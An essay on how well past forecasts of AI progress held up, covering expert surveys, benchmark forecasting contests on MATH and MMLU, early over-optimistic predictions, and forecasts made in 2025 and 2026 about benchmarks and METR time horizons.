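In 2016 Katja Grace asked leading AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 researchers answered. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the answers in 2023 and found them impressively balanced, with six milestones reached earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

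The researchers' forecasts were about right on average, but they got the order of the milestones nearly backwards. Six milestones, mostly in language and programming, came four or five years early, and the researchers had given each of them a median forecast of 2026, then ten years away. The overdue milestones, half of them video games, had median forecasts between 2020 and 2023.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 740 researchers and the same wording. The table compares some of the medians.

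| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
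| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

AI had already passed the milestones in the first two rows when the second survey went out, yet the researchers predicted that it would reach them three to five years later. Perhaps they suspected a trick question or did not follow work outside their own specialty. But they did no better on milestones that AI had not yet reached. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five that they had expected to take between four and ten years.

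Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the date. Forecasts made only this way would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, while forecasts tied to fixed dates would not have moved. The median shift was three years. The wording of the question affected forecasts even more. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when Grace asked about automating every occupation, it was 2138.

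Alexander's favourable verdict on the 2016 survey also came too early to take account of results in mathematics. According to Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs by August. The 2016 median forecast for such work was forty years too late. Researchers in 2022 moved the median 29 years earlier, which was still eleven years too late.

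Counting breakthroughs predicted AI progress no better than asking people for dates. In late 2018, *Thoughts on short timelines* put the chance of artificial general intelligence within ten years at no more than 1% to 2%, largely because nothing comparable to AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in March 2016, seemed to have appeared since. The transformer had appeared in 2017, but few people outside language research would have counted it as a breakthrough at the time. This is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from the number of recent breakthroughs.

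A reader who replied to that essay predicted that AI would pass many of the most impressive benchmarks within a decade, including high school mathematics and writing news text that nobody could tell from a journalist's. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the mathematics prediction came true with years to spare.

### The MATH contest

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had helped create the MATH benchmark of competition problems, commissioned forecasts of AI progress. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money by predicting the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for each June until 2025. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of MATH. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, and that the actual best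 score was 50.3%.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where they expected 57.1% and the best model got about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of their forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted in recognizing actions in videos, and somewhat slower in classifying images altered to fool the model.

The size of the error on MATH was partly luck. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and the result came out on the forecasts' target date. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have overestimated progress. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly high. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a strong track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score. Minerva's score in June 2022 was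 already around their 75th percentile for 2026.

A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that when the forecasters made their predictions, there was hardly a trend to extend, because only a couple of models had been tested on MATH, all with very low scores. The better guide was how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On the language benchmark LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

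The next round of forecasts was much more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt and the users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the scores for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median, and MMLU reached 86.4%, slightly above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus forecasts were a little more accurate than his. The lead time was again about a year, but models could now solve half the problems. The improvement therefore fits Erdil's distinction well, but it does not prove it, because the forecasters had also just learned from a large mistake.

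Hypermind's forecasters did not learn much from their earlier errors. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would give 74.2%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, also did badly in the first round of a separate tournament. They gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024, apparently because they had not heard of Minerva.

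### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some early predictions about AI erred in the other direction and were too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their sources, places the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a "really useful artificial brain" in twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he was predicting that a machine far cleverer than any person would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years.

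Some of these researchers believed that whatever made a program good at chess would turn out to be the core of general intelligence. They extrapolated from a few impressive demonstrations and expected AI to spread from one task to all the others almost at once, which is nearly the reverse of the economists' mistake.

The most quoted early prediction, which Carlini uses as a warning, is Minsky's claim that machines would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. It comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine and is probably not genuine, since Minsky denied having made it and other researchers complained that the journalist had invented quotations. A survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, is better evidence of what the field expected. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, the largest group, 42%, gave the most cautious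 answer, more than fifty years. Another 32% said twenty to fifty years, and the 27% who said within twenty years were wrong.

Early demonstrations of driverless cars were real but misleading, because a car that drives well nearly all the time can give an excellent demonstration and still need a driver. A German team had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway in 1987, and a minivan crossed the United States in 1995 with nobody's hands on the wheel. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) observed that three decades after the first of these drives, nobody could yet buy a ride in a driverless car. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car.

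Brooks also gives an example of a regular trend that led to a bad forecast. The storage of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007, and Brooks used to show research sponsors where this was heading. Ten more doublings would have made it about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017. The largest iPod that year had 128, so the extrapolation was more than a thousand times too high. The trend ended because customers had no reason to pay for more storage once a player could hold their whole music collection, not because the technology had failed.

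Gordon Moore had even less data in 1965, when he fitted a trend to four data points for the number of components on a chip and extrapolated it ten years ahead. The growth continued for about fifty years, although the doubling time gradually lengthened from one year to more than two. Nobody could have distinguished this case from the iPod's by the number of data points or the closeness of the fit, but they could have by knowing why people bought iPods.

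Brooks concluded that deep learning's success was an isolated event and no reason to expect regular gains of the same kind. As evidence of how far AI had to go, Brooks noted that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was true in 2017, but it was a poor guide to the next ten years. Brooks was right about music players and cars but greatly underestimated the pace of progress in software.

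### 2025 and 2026

By 2025 forecasters had far more data. At the start of that year, 421 people predicted how far AI would advance by the end of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
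| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

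The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. The FrontierMath forecast is weak evidence that people can predict progress on tasks AI can hardly do, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% by the time many of them answered. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory, overestimating some and underestimating others. Part of the error on revenue came from an outdated starting figure. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed would have given only $19 billion.

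Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and the rest expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for the coming year were about equally accurate, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who is right about the next fifteen.

METR's chart of time horizons, the length of tasks AI models can complete, convinced some readers in 2025 and drew criticism from others. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected that the trend line had too few data points, that it implied AI would not complete month-long tasks until between late 2028 and early 2031, and that models without reasoning had stalled at tasks of a few minutes. In the comments, the post's author said they thought progress had been slowing for a couple of years. In 2026 the author added a note to the top of the post saying they appeared to have been wrong.

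The note does not specify which claims it withdraws, and the complaint about too few points was fair. But the critic had also written that if general AI were coming before 2030, Claude would be better at the video game Pokémon and language models would have produced a few new discoveries. By the summer of 2026, Claude models had finished two Pokémon games and AI had settled open problems in mathematics. These results match the signs the critic had chosen, though they don't show that general AI is near.

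People who trusted the trend line also underestimated the pace of progress. On January 14, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that this was no longer very plausible, after Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Those tasks all take more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. At the pace since late 2025, the time horizon of a working week that GPT-6 Astra reached in September would grow to a little under 100 hours by the end of December, so the new guess may turn out slightly too high.

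Cotra had also made ten forecasts about particular tasks, five with an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and five with a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen by the end of the year. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of them, getting a perfect Olympiad score and finishing a Pokémon game, and had probably done two more. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, but no AI was close to being able to organize a wedding. Cotra added that the tasks had to be easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

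Even specialists with years of data underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before its investigation of Anthropic pointed to a doubling. Forecasts for ordinary work may instead have been too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks that agents can handle by more than a hundredfold.

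### Lead times, straight lines and famous forecasts

A short lead time helped forecasters only when AI could already do part of the task. One year was short enough for most of the 2025 benchmarks, but not for MATH in 2021, and in 2022 researchers thought AI was years away from tasks that ChatGPT would do within three months. When forecasts looked ten or more years ahead, errors reached decades in both directions. Brooks cites the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Forecasts about driverless cars fit the first half, but most benchmark forecasts since 2021 do not, because people underestimated progress even over the following year.

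Over a year or two, extending trends in a straight line has usually predicted AI progress better than intuition has. Epoch AI read forecasters' reasons for their Cybench predictions and found that many who guessed too low had not extended the existing trend. They had reasoned that the tasks were hard or that companies would not want to publish high scores. METR's long-run trend line was too low for 2026, but the S-curve published that February was much further off. Judgement improved forecasts when it was specific. For example, Steinhardt's good forecasts for 2023 combined the trend with a list of likely improvements, such as larger models.

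Grades for forecasts are rougher than they look, because a good forecast counts as a miss if it comes true after its deadline. The annual State of AI Report, which scores its own predictions after a year, finds that its misses have more to do with timing than with direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this wrong a year later, but the prediction has since come true.

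A larger problem is that these forecasts can't show how often extrapolation fails. Nearly all of them are famous, and people remember a forecast because it was badly wrong or strikingly right. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions in one widely used collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Erdil chose cases that illustrate an argument.

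Forecasting sites come closer to a fair sample because they keep every question. Alexander cites a comparison of Metaculus's forecasts with a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the rule by 0.88 points on 56 questions about AI and by 1.25 on all 1,373 questions, so AI was harder to predict, unless the site asks harder questions about it. A review for Open Philanthropy mentions an earlier study of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had predicted faster progress than occurred. That study dates from July 2021, before Minerva, ChatGPT and the reasoning models exceeded many forecasters' expectations.
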